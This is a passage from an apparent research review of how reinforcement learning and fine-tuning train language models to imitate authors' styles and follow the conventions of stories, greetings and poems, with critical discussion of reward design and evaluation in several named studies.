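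Multiplying the three scores can create misleading pairs. Suppose one rewrite scores 0.9 for style, 0.6 for meaning and 0.9 for fluency, while another scores 0.3, 0.9 and 0.9. The products are 0.49 and 0.24, so the first rewrite wins, and the pair teaches the model to sacrifice meaning. Liu and May counted how often the winning rewrite scored lower on each measure, and put exponents on the three scores to keep those counts in balance. A version without the exponents did slightly better on the overall product but preserved meaning much less well.

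With the weights, the overall score on the eleven styles rose from 0.264 after supervised fine-tuning to 0.474, against 0.395 for the best earlier system. These scores came from the same three reward models. Seven language researchers then judged 165 rewrites from this system and two others. The classifier gave these rewrites average style scores of 0.79, 0.58 and 0.16, but the researchers' style judgments did not differ significantly between the systems. Liu and May attribute this to how hard the task is for untrained people, which is plausible, and the sample was small. But the classifier may also respond to features that readers don't associate with the style. The trained model sometimes repeated itself or invented content, perhaps because training had made words common in the target style too probable.

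### Rewarding resemblance to four novels

In *Capturing Classic Authorial Style in Long-Form Story Generation with GRPO Fine-Tuning*, Liu, Bahja and colleagues (2025) attempted the harder task of training a model to write new stories of 1,200 to 1,500 words in the style of Mark Twain, Jane Austen, Charles Dickens or Thomas Hardy. They represented each author with one book: *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, *Pride and Prejudice*, *A Tale of Two Cities* and *Tess of the d'Urbervilles*.

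The researchers first trained a style judge. They took an embedding model designed to match texts by meaning and retrained it on pairs of passages from 978 out-of-copyright books by 489 authors. The target similarity was 1 for passages from different books by the same author and 0 for passages by different authors. Both passages always came from the same subject category, such as adventure stories or historical fiction, so the judge could not rely only on broad differences in subject. It could still use finer ones, because a writer's two adventure novels may both be set in the Arctic.

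A reward that is always close to 0 or 1 gives little guidance to a model that has half learned a style. To create targets in between, the researchers deleted 10% to 90% of the sentences in a passage, had a language model fill the gaps, and paired the altered passages with each other. If r1 and r2 are the shares of sentences replaced, the target is

((1 − r1²)(1 − r2²))², rounded to the nearest tenth.

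Two passages by the same author have a target of 0.7 when 30% of their sentences are replaced. Pairs with targets above 0.5 are by the same author, and pairs with targets below 0.5 are by different authors. The targets below 0.5 are odd because they fall as more of each passage is replaced, from 0.3 at 50% to 0.1 at 70%, although more text from the same language model should make the passages more alike.

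Retraining did make the judge better at recognising authors. Before retraining, the average similarity between passages of 1,500 words was 0.81 for the same author and 0.79 for different authors. Afterwards the averages were 0.66 and 0.35, on authors who were not in the training data.

The second step was supervised fine-tuning of an 8-billion-parameter model. A larger model, GPT-oss-120B, wrote about 80,000 stories from 50 plots, then imitated the four books using passages from them in its prompt. The style judge filtered all this material before the smaller model was trained on it.

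In the third step, the researchers used GRPO to train a separate copy of the small model for each author. The policy wrote 16 stories for each prompt, and each story's reward was

r = 0.6 · style + 0.3 · content + 0.1 · completeness.

The style term is the judge's similarity score between the story and a passage from the target book. For the content term, a different AI judge gives up to 9 points for grammar, clarity, coherence and concision, and halves them if the story ignores the requested plot. The total is then divided by ten. The completeness term checks the length and a required closing line. Only the style term measures the requested style, and the content term mostly measures general writing quality. A story with a similarity of 0.75, 7 content points and full marks for completeness scores 0.45 + 0.21 + 0.10 = 0.76. Raising the similarity by 0.1 adds as much to the score as two more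 content points.

The two main terms, style and content, can conflict. Huckleberry Finn tells his story in ungrammatical dialect, which is a large part of the book's voice, but the content rubric deducts points for grammatical errors. Dickens's long sentences aren't concise either. Because style has twice the weight, the policy may still gain by imitating these habits, but it gains less than it would from the style term alone.

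The researchers chose the KL penalty by trying five values of β on Twain. Smaller values generally gave higher rewards and steadier training, while at 0.002 and above training often deteriorated partway through. They settled on 0.0005, which did slightly better than no penalty. At that value, under the exact solution given earlier, a reward difference of 0.01 would multiply the odds in favor of the higher-reward output by e^20, or almost 500 million. Such a weak penalty hardly restricts how far the policy can move, so in practice the small learning rate and short training limited it instead.

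To report results, Liu, Bahja and colleagues rescaled the judge's similarity s:

score = (s − a) / (b − a), with results below 0 set to 0 and results above 1 set to 1.

Here a is the similarity that a quarter of different-author pairs fall below, and b is the similarity that a quarter of same-author pairs exceed. In the study, a is 0.226 and b is 0.816 for 1,500-word passages, so a similarity of 0.7 becomes a score of 0.80. The table shows the average scores when the prompt contained no sample passage. The last column gives the best result among three other open models, with 27 to 70 billion parameters.

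| Author | GRPO-trained model (8B) | GPT-oss-120B | Best of three other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austen | 0.984 | 0.521 | 0.422 |
| Twain | 0.962 | 0.663 | 0.496 |
| Hardy | 0.819 | 0.511 | 0.337 |
| Dickens | 0.807 | 0.370 | 0.298 |

The trained models score 0.893 on average. Adding sample passages to the prompt lowered their scores by only about 0.01 and raised GPT-oss-120B's by at most 0.07. The researchers suggest that the trained models may smooth away the French phrases in *A Tale of Two Cities* and the dialect and archaic words in *Tess*, which could explain the lower scores for Dickens and Hardy.

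### How much the four-author scores prove

GRPO can produce stories that this judge rates highly, but the results are weak evidence that the stories sound like the authors. The same judge filtered the fine-tuning data, supplied most of the reward and gave the final scores, while the untrained models were never adjusted to its scoring. If the judge scores stories higher for period vocabulary or names like "Mr. Bennet", a model trained on those scores will learn to use them. Liu, Bahja and colleagues acknowledge that the judge may still respond to shared words and meanings, since it began as a model for matching texts by meaning.

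The references were not properly held out either. The study kept ten of the 50 plots for testing but had already used them in supervised fine-tuning. The scoring passages came from the same four books that supplied the reward, and the study describes no passages reserved for testing. It did keep *Pride and Prejudice* and *Tess* out of the judge's training data, so the judge's scores for Austen and Hardy didn't depend on having trained on those novels. That is a useful check on the judge but not on the policy, whose reward came from the same books throughout.

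On the rescaled measure, pairs of real 1,500-word passages by the same author have a median score of about 0.78. All four trained models average more than that, and the Austen model is close to the maximum. This is probably because the real pairs come from two different books, while the model was trained to match a single book, and not because an 8-billion-parameter model writes more like Austen than Austen usually does. In Jung and An's *SeenRef* experiments, adapters also outscored real authors when compared against training texts. To test for Austen's style in general, the researchers could have scored the stories against *Emma* or *Persuasion*.

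It is also unclear how much GRPO contributed. The published scores compare the final models with untrained ones but omit the small model's scores right after supervised fine-tuning. That earlier training, on imitations selected by the judge, may have produced much of the gain. No people rated the stories. The researchers also note that, with only 50 plots and a single prompt format, the policy may have learned a few high-scoring patterns, such as similar openings, that would not carry over to other requests.

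### Fine-tuning on an author's books

To test this with readers, Chakrabarty and colleagues chose 50 well-known authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood, and recruited 28 writers from leading American MFA (Master of Fine Arts) programmes in creative writing. For each author, three of these writers each wrote an excerpt of up to 450 words in that author's style. They worked from 20 sample passages, a description of the author's voice and a detailed summary of a real passage by the author, which set the excerpt's content.

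In the first condition, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro worked from the same instructions. In the second, the researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. They split the books into passages of 250 to 650 words, had GPT-4o describe the content of each passage, and trained the model to write the passage from the description. This is supervised fine-tuning, which uses no reward or preference pairs. The training data did not include the original passages that the writing tasks were based on.

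Readers then saw a human excerpt and an AI excerpt side by side in random order, without knowing which was which. To judge style, they also saw the author's real passage and chose the excerpt that better captured its style and voice. To judge quality, they saw only the two excerpts and chose the better-written one. The readers were the 28 MFA writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated people from an online panel. Together they made 10,920 judgments. The table gives the odds ratios, where values above 1 mean that readers preferred the AI excerpt.

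| Readers and question | Prompted AI | Fine-tuned AI |
|---|---|---|
| MFA-trained, style | 0.16 | 8.16 |
| MFA-trained, quality | 0.13 | 1.87 |
| General, style | 1.06 | 16.65 |
| General, quality | 1.82 | 5.42 |

These odds ratios make the readers' preferences look stronger than they were. Each ratio divides the odds of choosing the AI excerpt by the odds of choosing the human one, which amounts to squaring the ordinary odds. The ratio of 8.16 for style therefore means that MFA-trained readers chose the fine-tuned model's excerpt an estimated 74% of the time, not that they chose it eight times as often as the human one. For quality, they chose it an estimated 58% of the time. By the same arithmetic, they chose prompted AI a little over a quarter of the time on both questions. The reversal after fine-tuning is still large, and it is much stronger for style than for quality.

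Unlike the MFA-trained readers, the general readers had no clear preference on style before fine-tuning and already preferred the AI excerpts for quality. They also agreed with each other on style only slightly more than chance would predict, with a kappa of 0.10 (where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), compared with 0.58 for the MFA-trained readers. A preference dataset collected from general readers would therefore have contained little information about the author's style.

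One effect of fine-tuning was to remove the default style. Pangram, a program for detecting AI text, flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts and 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Among MFA-trained readers, cliché density accounted for about 16% of the link between looking machine-made and losing the comparison. After fine-tuning, that share was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Some of the gain in style scores may therefore come from no longer sounding like a chatbot rather than from sounding like a particular novelist. The study did not compare the right author's model with another author's model, which would help to separate the two effects.

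The study has other limitations. Each fine-tuned model contributed only one excerpt, which readers compared with three human ones. The finding that the AI won more than half of the style comparisons for 29 of the 30 authors therefore rests on 30 AI passages, and another sample from the same model might have done worse. The human writers worked from 20 sample passages, while each model had learned from everything the author had published. The two AI conditions also used different sets of authors and models, so they differed in more than fine-tuning. But these limitations don't undermine the main result. Blinded readers compared the outputs with a held-out passage on the same content, and no study of rewards for authorial style has used as strong a test.

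The prompted models in the study date from 2024. Later models may do better, but *PersonalBench* (2026), a test of style imitation covering 50 authors, suggests that the difficulty remains. Prompting gave each author a recognisable voice, but that voice was still mostly the model's. *PersonalBench* used LUAR to compare texts that a model had written for the same author and found that they resembled each other, with an AUC of 0.918. When it compared the model's texts with the authors' real writing, the AUC was only 0.632, where guessing gives 0.5.

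### What preferences add to examples

Preference pairs can show a model what to avoid, which example texts alone cannot. *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* (Shaikh, Lam and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea in DITTO, a method for cases where a person can supply fewer than ten samples. DITTO first fine-tunes the model briefly on the samples. The model then writes its own responses to the same prompts, and in most pairs the person's text is marked as better than the model's. For the ship's log, a real entry would be preferred to the model's entry about the same morning.

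As the model improves, its new responses become the rejected examples in new pairs, so a handful of the person's writing samples can generate any number of pairs. In each DPO batch, 70% of the pairs rank the person's text above the model's latest output, and 20% rank it above older output. The remaining 10% rank a later output above an earlier one, which assumes that the model improves with every round. Shaikh and colleagues observed this improvement in practice but can't guarantee it.

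When DITTO and supervised fine-tuning were given the same samples of emails, blog posts and news articles by particular authors, DITTO's win rate was 11 percentage points higher on average, with GPT-4 as the judge. In a study of email writing with 16 people, its advantage was 12 points. This is the best direct evidence that preference pairs add something to examples, although the people produced their samples by editing GPT-4's drafts. A weakness of the pairs is that if a person's emails happen to be short, the model may learn brevity before it learns their voice.

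The advantage is less clear when models have whole books to learn from. Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *EDITORS Know Your Style!*, compared several methods on 30 authors from Project Gutenberg, including Jack London and Oscar Wilde. Each system wrote passages in every author's style, one for each of seven one-sentence summaries, such as a group of people surviving after getting stranded. Six authorship classifiers then tried to identify the author, and two AI judges rated how well each passage followed its summary. Overlap is BLEU, which measures the word sequences shared with the author's training texts. All scores are out of 100.

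| Method | Author identified | Summary followed | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, prompted | 10.8 | 99.9 | 16.5 |
| Fine-tuning on the author's books | 44.3 | 59.6 | 47.2 |
| ASTRAPOP | 46.0 | 3.7 | 27.1 |
| EDITORS | 55.1 | 68.2 | 27.4 |

ASTRAPOP and ordinary fine-tuning were almost equal on style. ASTRAPOP's output shared less wording with the training texts but almost completely ignored the requested content. Asked for the survival story in the style of the American novelist Hamlin Garland, it produced a conversation between Mrs. Lambert, Serviss and Clarke, who are characters in Garland's novel *The Tyranny of the Dark*. A classifier could easily identify Garland from such names alone. The comparison is somewhat unfair to ASTRAPOP, which Liu, Agarwal and May designed to rewrite existing texts, not to compose a passage from one sentence.

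EDITORS, also a form of supervised fine-tuning, had the best style score. Wang, Lau and colleagues first had a language model reduce each passage to plain factual statements. They trained an adapter on those statements to find the directions in the model's internal activations that mainly carried content, then blocked those directions while training a second adapter on the original passages. When they instead began with some ordinary training on the passages, the style score hardly changed (54.1), but the score for following the summary fell to 39.2 and overlap rose to 45.6. A style score can therefore stay the same while a model follows the request less and reuses more of the author's material. No human readers took part in the evaluation. Four of the six classifiers had been trained with the EDITORS method, although all six ranked the systems in the same order.

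In direct comparisons so far, preference training has shown a clear advantage mainly when samples are scarce. ASTRAPOP and Liu and May's method both improved on their fine-tuned starting points according to their reward models, but in both studies people's judgments of style did not differ significantly between the systems compared. In Jung and An's small pilot, DPO added nothing measurable to fine-tuned adapters. None of these studies took a model already fine-tuned on an author's complete works, trained it further on preferences and asked blinded readers to compare the two versions. For now, fine-tuning is the better-supported method for an author with several books, and preference pairs are most promising for someone who can supply only a few emails.

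## Can a model be trained in the conventions of stories, articles and poems?

Preference training can make a small model write stories and greetings that both AI judges and people rate as better. For poetic metre, training on labelled examples has worked very well without preference feedback. Most of the story and greeting experiments rewarded general quality within one kind of writing, so they are only indirect evidence that a model can follow the conventions of whichever genre a prompt requests.

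### Conventions as rewards

When a program can check a convention, such as a poem's syllable count or a news report's length, the result can serve directly as the reward. That reward can be all or nothing, but partial credit is more useful in GRPO, because a group in which every poem scores 0 gives the model nothing to learn from. For syllable counts, a suitable reward would be

1 − (total number of missing or extra syllables) / (number of lines × target number of syllables).

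If the target is 8 and four lines have 8, 8, 7 and 10 syllables, the total error is 3 and the reward is 1 − 3/32, or 0.91.

*LyriCAR* (2025) uses GRPO with rewards of this sort to train Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to translate song lyrics. One reward measures how closely the output matches a target syllable count, and another averages how closely each line rhymes with the next. Even a checkable reward teaches a convention only as the programmer has defined it. The rhyme reward suits lyrics that keep a single rhyme, but it would give a verse rhyming ABAB a low score because the neighbouring lines don't rhyme.

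A checker can also help a model correct a poem without training. In *LLMs Got Rhythm?* (2026), a program applies rules of Greek syllabification and stress to each pair of rhyming words in a model's draft. If it finds errors, the model receives a list of them and tries again, up to 15 times. This may fix that poem, but the model is still just as likely to make the same mistakes in its next one.

Scoring voice, pacing and tone requires a judge. Ren, He and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Trade-off*, combined program checks with a reward model to train models to follow instructions with up to five constraints. Programs checked 23 types of constraint, such as the frequency of words in capitals, and scored each constraint 1 if the response met it and 0 if not. For 25 other types, including imitation of a particular author's style, the reward model estimated the probability that the response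 met the constraint. GRPO then used the average of these scores as its reward.

Averaging scores across constraints lets high scores on easy constraints offset low scores on difficult ones. Suppose a user requests a sonnet in a weary tone, and the reward averages scores for line count, rhyme and tone. A poem with perfect form and a tone score of 0.2 gets (1 + 1 + 0.2) / 3 = 0.73. A poem with one line too few, correct rhymes and a tone score of 0.9 gets (0 + 1 + 0.9) / 3 = 0.63. Training on these two poems would therefore favour the first, even though it is barely weary.

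The reward model's training data is also a concern for style. Ren and colleagues trained it on the language model's own responses. They counted a response as meeting a constraint if the prompt had included that constraint, and as failing if the prompt had left it out. This avoids human labelling, and the labels agreed closely with people's judgments overall. For an author's style, however, the positive examples are the language model's own imitations, so the reward model may learn to recognise those imitations rather than the author's actual style.

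The program checks helped with constraints that a program could verify. When the reward model scored every constraint instead, a 7-billion-parameter model's result on IFEval, a test of checkable instructions, fell from 71.7 to 67.5. Its score on WritingBench, which covers many kinds of writing, was 5.6 out of 10 either way. Meeting more of a prompt's constraints did not reliably lead to better writing. The full training raised this model's WritingBench score only from 5.3 to 5.6, and it lowered a stronger model's score from 7.6 to 7.1.

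### A rubric for short stories

Apart from length, a short story has few conventions that a program can check. *POLARIS* (Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues, 2026) therefore used an AI judge with a detailed rubric to train Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters. The data came from 100 anthologies with stories by 431 authors. The researchers derived a prompt from each story, which gave them 1,388 pairs of prompts and human stories, with no story longer than 4,000 words. The training rewarded general story quality, including how well a story fulfils its prompt, and did not teach the model to switch between named styles.

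During training, Gemini 3 Flash scored every story on six dimensions that add points and ten that subtract them.

| Adds points | Maximum | Subtracts points | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fulfilment of the prompt | 15 | Breaking the prompt's rules | 15 |
| Plot, pacing and ending | 20 | Incoherence and contradictions | 20 |
| Depth of character | 15 | Generic language | 15 |
| Distinctive voice | 15 | Summary and abstraction | 15 |
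| Concrete scenes | 20 | Over-explanation and moralising | 15 |
| Theme, emotion and subtext | 15 | Drift and padding | 20 |
| | | Poor dialogue | 15 |
| | | Mechanical errors | 8 |
| | | Predictability | 8 |
| | | Overwrought language | 20 |

The judge can also add up to 8 points for a merit that the rubric doesn't cover, or subtract up to 8 for a fault that it doesn't cover. It has to give reasons for each score and quote from the story. A story with 75 positive points, 30 negative points and no extras gets 45, which the researchers divide by the maximum of 108 to get 0.42. Programs then apply penalties for repetition, wrong length and blank output, so the reward covers both the conventions that the judge scores and those that a program can check.

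The rubric shows which qualities changed, and its authors can edit it, whereas a reward model trained on preference pairs would give only one number. The rubric also reflects a particular idea of what a story should be. Readers expect a fable to state its moral, for instance, but the rubric can subtract up to 15 points for moralising. A fable wouldn't necessarily lose those points, because the judge is supposed to forgive choices that look purposeful and effective. Still, the rubric rewards dramatised scenes and unstated meanings, which fit a modern literary story better than a fairy tale.

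### Human stories inside the group

As GRPO training goes on, a model's stories can start to earn very similar rewards, which may slow or stop its progress. Rajendhran and colleagues therefore put one human story into every group alongside five by the model. The training program computes the probability that the model gives to each token of the human story, then changes those probabilities as it would for one of the model's own stories.

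The mean and standard deviation are computed from the rewards of the model's five stories alone. The human story's advantage is the number of standard deviations its reward is above that mean, multiplied by a weight. The weight rises from 0 to 0.4 over the first 15 of 160 training steps. Suppose the model's stories get rewards of 0.30, 0.35, 0.40, 0.45 and 0.50, and the human story gets 0.65. The mean is 0.40 and the standard deviation is 0.071, so the human story is 3.54 standard deviations above the mean. At full weight its advantage is 1.41, the same as that of the model's best story.

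This partly overcomes a limit of ordinary GRPO, which can reinforce only what the model already writes. It resembles supervised fine-tuning, except that the judge's score determines how much each human story counts. A human story that scored below the model's average would have a negative advantage, so training would make its wording less probable.

GPT-5.4, which was not used in the training, then scored stories for 180 new prompts. The table shows average scores on the training rubric, which run from −159 to 108, and on EQ-Bench Longform, a separate rubric that covers many of the same qualities.

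| Version | Training rubric, all lengths | Training rubric, 8,000–12,000 words requested | EQ-Bench Longform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B before training | 18.5 | −11.8 | 42.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | −60.6 | −71.2 | 26.0 |
| GRPO | 49.7 | 37.7 | 58.2 |
| GRPO with human stories | 52.1 | 44.1 | 59.8 |
| Human authors | 68.7 | 71.4 | 74.2 |

GRPO accounts for most of the gain. The human stories added 2.4 points on average, and 6.4 when the prompt asked for far longer stories than any in the training data. The researchers trained each version only once, so the average difference could be due to chance. Supervised fine-tuning on the same stories did very badly, and its outputs averaged more than twice the requested length. Chakrabarty and colleagues had much better results from fine-tuning on one author's complete works, so the failure may reflect this set-up, which had about three stories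 per author, rather than a general weakness of the method.

### How the story reward went wrong

An earlier version of the rubric rewarded the positive dimensions but had no penalty for overwrought language, and the models began to write ornate phrases and strained metaphors. A judge can mistake unusual phrases and dense sensory detail for a distinctive voice and vivid scenes. The researchers therefore added a penalty of up to 20 points, which applies when there are too many metaphors, even if each one is good.

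The penalty did not solve the problem. On EQ-Bench Longform, where 20 is the worst score, training only lowered the model's score from 15.5 to 14.5 for purple prose and from 17.4 to 16.3 for forced poetry or metaphor. GPT-5.4's own stories got 6.8 and 8.4. Training greatly improved most other dimensions.

A short story can also lose fewer points than a full-length story of the same quality, because it gives the judge fewer sentences in which to find faults. To counter this, the researchers multiplied the reward by the square root of the story's length divided by the target length, with a minimum of 0.15. A story a quarter as long as requested therefore keeps half its reward. But halving a negative reward brings it closer to zero, which favours the short story. The separate penalty for missing the target length has to prevent that, and the researchers couldn't make it very large because a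 dominant length penalty often destabilised training.

These measures worked well within the range of the training data. The final model's stories averaged 99% of the requested length for requests of 1,000 to 4,000 words, but 72% for requests of 8,000 to 12,000.

Two readers with experience in copyediting or freelance writing also rated 60 texts without knowing which model had written them. Counting a tie as half a win, the trained model won 67.5% of comparisons with the model it was trained from, with a 95% interval from 55% to 80%. It won 51.2% against a model three times its size, so the two were about equal. The readers often praised the trained model's voice and atmosphere, but also found its language too heavy and noticed contradictions. The two readers agreed only moderately in their ratings.

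One example shows how a general score can miss that a story fails at its genre. The prompt asked for an extremely scary ghost story with clear internal logic, and the trained model's response began by measuring rooms "in latency". A benchmark's AI judge gave the story 83 out of 100, with full marks for accuracy and coherence. One reader gave it 1 out of 5 and wrote, "Not scary. Not a ghost story." The other gave it 4 and called it deeply creative.

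### Articles and reviews

*POLARIS* trained almost entirely on fiction, so its results on other kinds of writing show how far the training transfers. The table gives scores out of 10 on parts of WritingBench, with Gemini 3.1 Pro judging by criteria written for each prompt.

| Kind of writing | Before training | GRPO | GRPO with human stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plot development | 6.36 | 8.43 | 8.57 |
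| Fan fiction | 6.85 | 8.95 | 8.60 |
| Biography | 4.50 | 6.43 | 6.03 |
| Book review | 6.19 | 5.66 | 6.31 |
| Reading reflection | 5.85 | 4.90 | 7.10 |
| Poetry | 7.50 | 7.60 | 6.97 |

There were only about five prompts of each kind, so many of these differences may be noise. Fiction improved greatly in both trained versions, but learning to dramatise a scene doesn't necessarily teach a model to evaluate a book. Scores for book reviews hardly changed, and scores for reflections on reading rose in one version and fell in the other.

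Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained on a wider range of writing. In *Writing-Zero*, they describe a fault they call over-explanation, in which a model adds a long account of how well its text meets the request, even when the text doesn't meet it. Ordinary reward models often encourage this. It would also break a convention of articles, since a newspaper column doesn't end by explaining how it followed the brief.

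Jia and colleagues instead use a reward model that writes out a comparison of two responses. It sets out principles for the particular request, criticises both responses and scores each from 0 to 10. To prepare it, they first collected sample critiques from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which gave the first response the higher score about 60% of the time. They kept only the pairs for which Claude chose the right response in both orders. They then trained the reward model further, rewarding it for agreeing with known preferences but giving less credit when its two scores were close.

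To train the policy, they pick one response at random from each group as a temporary reference and compare the others with it. A response gets +1 if it beats the reference and −1 otherwise. If the reference is the third best of four essays, the best two get +1 and the worst gets −1. This avoids scoring essays on an absolute scale, but a narrow win earns the same reward as an easy one.

With this method, Qwen3-32B-Base improved steadily without first undergoing supervised fine-tuning, and it was less prone to exploiting the reward than the same model trained with a single-score reward model. That comparison of training progress uses scores from another reward model. The training targeted general writing quality, and the principles vary with the request, so genre conventions can affect the reward only when the model includes them among its principles.

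LongWriter-Zero, a 32-billion-parameter model, was trained on prompts that asked for 10,000 words or more, with separate rewards for length, quality and formatting. Rajendhran and colleagues tested it on shorter requests. When they asked for stories of 2,000 to 3,000 words, the median output was 10,990 words. Across all their story prompts, 58% of the non-empty lines in a typical output exactly repeated an earlier line. The test was harsh because the model had not trained on short fiction. It repeated itself much less on two benchmarks where its outputs averaged around 3,000 words. Still, the model had plainly learned a habit of writing at great length rather than how to adjust length on request.

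These experiments provide little evidence about articles. None of them rewarded the conventions that distinguish a news report, such as putting the main facts first. They also didn't test whether a model could follow those conventions when asked and drop them when the prompt called for an essay.

### Greetings

The evidence is more direct for Chinese greetings for festivals or personal occasions, a short functional form. In *Igniting Creative Writing in Small Language Models*, Wei, Lu and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to write these greetings and compared two sources of reward. They trained for quality within the genre rather than for different styles on request. Their evaluation rubric weighted language and creativity at 30% each, emotional resonance and cultural appropriateness at 15% each, and richness of content at 10%.

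The first source was a reward model trained on preference pairs created by five AI agents. One found examples of good greetings, two argued for and against a candidate, a fourth gave a verdict and a fifth reviewed the reasoning. They produced 7,896 pairs from 10,000 real requests.

The second source was a language model that judged greetings directly, following written principles, and gave 1 for a good greeting and 0 for a bad one. To improve the judge's instructions, the researchers had another model write bad greetings that were hard to tell from good ones, and the judge tried to spot them. When the judge was wrong, a third model analysed the mistake and suggested a change to the instructions.

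Human experts then decided what share of each system's greetings was excellent.

| System | Common greetings, such as New Year | Other greetings, such as for a new car |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 57.6% | 53.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 90.0% | 86.2% |
| Fine-tuning, then GRPO with the reward model | 94.6% | 91.2% |
| GRPO with the judge, no fine-tuning | 95.0% | 92.4% |
| Fine-tuning, then GRPO with the judge | 93.0% | 90.2% |
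| DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model | 93.0% | 85.6% |

Supervised fine-tuning alone produced most of the improvement. Preference training added about five points for the common greetings and slightly more for the others, where good examples are presumably harder to find. The best versions of the judge and the reward model differ by only 0.4 and 1.2 points, though Wei and colleagues consider the judge clearly better. The judge does have a practical advantage, because it worked without fine-tuning first, whereas training with the reward model from the same starting point failed to converge.

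The judge was also quite lenient. In a test on 1,000 good and 1,000 bad greetings, labelled by how often people had clicked on and copied them, it accepted 97.7% of the good ones and about 27% of the bad ones (calculated from the published precision). A reward of 0 or 1 also gives GRPO no information when every greeting in a group passes, so the judge could do little to move a model from acceptable greetings to exceptional ones.

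### Poems

Chatbots could follow some poetic forms from a prompt alone by 2024. *Does ChatGPT Have a Poetic Style?* (Walsh, Preus and Gronski, 2024) compared 5,760 poems by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, in 24 forms or styles, with about 3,700 poems from two American poetry websites. GPT-4's sonnets almost always had exactly 14 lines, its villanelles usually had the required 19, and its sestinas usually had the required 39.

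Both models nevertheless had a strong default style for poetry. Four-line stanzas made up 60% of the stanzas in GPT-4's poems and 17% of those in the human poems. On average, 65% of the lines in a GPT-4 poem rhymed, compared with 29% in a human poem. GPT-4 sometimes used its default style instead of the requested form. When the researchers asked for a limerick of social commentary, which should have five lines rhyming AABBA, it wrote five four-line stanzas rhyming AABB. Walsh and colleagues did not test how much of this default came from preference training.

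GPT-4 kept to the standard length of a sonnet more strictly than the human poets did. Bino A. Realuyo, for example, gave "Euler's Equation" 15 lines and ended by calling the poem "a rebellion, the fifteenth line of a sonnet". A reward based on line count would score this poem as a failure. That reward suits a user who wants a regular sonnet, but it penalizes a poet's deliberate departure in the same way as a model's miscounting.

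Metre is harder to check than line count, and the strongest results come from supervised training. In *Shaer*, Abbas, Fakih and colleagues (2026) collected 116,032 classical Arabic poems and labelled each with its metre, metre variant, number of half-lines and a description of its content. They fine-tuned Yehia-7B, an Arabic language model, to write each poem from these labels. They used no preference feedback in training, and their tests measured how closely the poems followed the requested form.

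On 3,481 new requests, the fine-tuned model used the right metre 95.17% of the time, compared with 26.5% before fine-tuning. The share of poems with exactly the right number of half-lines rose from 44.5% to 83.4%. A trained classifier identified the metre by majority vote over the verses, so a poem with some faulty verses could still count as correct. If researchers used this classifier as a reward, the language model could learn to exploit its mistakes, a smaller risk with a program that only counts lines.

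The 91.75% figure for the metre's variant is less impressive than it looks. The researchers had assigned the standard variant by default to 95.6% of the poems in their collection, so a model that always wrote the standard variant in the right metre would score very well. An earlier poetry system matched the variant in 88.63% of cases without being told which variant to use. *Shaer* also did not measure rhyme, although classical Arabic poems normally keep one rhyme throughout.

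The fine-tuned model's poems had better form but were not better in every respect. Three AI judges scored the fine-tuned model higher for following the description and for poetic writing, but they gave the original model higher average scores for meaning, fluency and coherence. In a blind test, three of the researchers preferred the fine-tuned model on everything except meaning. They rated only the five poems from each system that the AI judges had ranked highest, so their ratings don't measure either system's typical output.

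A reward might help most with the number of half-lines. The fine-tuned model got this number exactly right in 98.4% of poems with one to three verses but in only 29.0% of those with 11 to 20. A program can check the number perfectly, and the model succeeds often enough for GRPO to reinforce its successes. If each attempt had a 29% chance of success, a group of eight would contain at least one correct poem about 94% of the time. *Shaer* has no version trained with rewards, so it is unknown whether this would work without harming the metre or the meaning.

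In one test of overall poem quality, reinforcement learning did better than supervised training. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) introduces RARO, a reinforcement learning method that learns from expert examples and has the model reason before it writes. Expert poems still won most of the comparisons, but models trained with RARO won up to 25.0% of the time, while the supervised versions never won more than 5.9%. The model's reasoning might include a requirement for free verse with natural rhythms, but the win rate doesn't measure whether the finished poem met it.

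Free verse has conventions too, though these are tendencies rather than rules. In *Detecting and Guiding LLM-Generated Korean Poetry with Interpretable Form-level Features*, Park, Yu and Kim (2026) measured five of them in modern Korean poems, including variation in line length, variety of line endings and the use of connecting words at the ends of lines. These features alone distinguished GPT-5.2's poems from human ones with an AUC of 0.964, where guessing gives 0.5. Language models therefore still had a recognisable default style in poetry after 2024, at least in Korean.

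Park and colleagues turned the features into prompt instructions, such as asking for less regular line lengths, and did no training. Without the instructions, an average of 36% of the lines in poems by GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3 ended with a connecting form, compared with 21% in human poems. The instructions reduced the models' figure to 25%. Five native speakers majoring in Korean literature then ranked GPT-5.2's poems and human poems by how naturally they read as human writing. Out of a possible 80 points, GPT-5.2's poems averaged 26.2 without the instructions and 45.0 with them, while the human poems averaged 48.8. The instructions had less effect on the spacing between words, closing only 13% of the gap between the models and the human poets.

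A program can compute all five features, so they could also serve as rewards. The target would have to be chosen carefully, because the human averages describe a whole collection. If the model were rewarded for matching the average variation in line length in every poem, it would learn to make all its poems equally irregular, whereas human poems differ in how irregular they are.

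## How well do reward models and AI judges recognise good writing?

Reward models and AI judges usually agree with people about good writing somewhat more often than chance, but how often depends heavily on the texts. Researchers test them on pairs of texts in which people have already picked the one they prefer. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the model picks the same text, so guessing scores 50%. General chat models used as judges score about 40% to 73%. Reward models trained on writing preferences score 68% to 78% on texts like those in their training data, but often score near chance on other kinds. These benchmarks measure agreement about general quality, and none directly tests whether a judge can recognise a requested style.

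### Votes on Reddit stories

*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) takes its preferences from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people post stories in response to a prompt and readers vote for the ones they like. It has 43,827 pairs of stories for training and 2,480 for testing. Both stories in a pair answer the same prompt, and the one with more votes counts as better.

A story can collect more votes because it has been online longer, so the researchers kept a pair only if the later story had more votes. Each story needed at least ten votes, and the winner had to lead by at least 25%.

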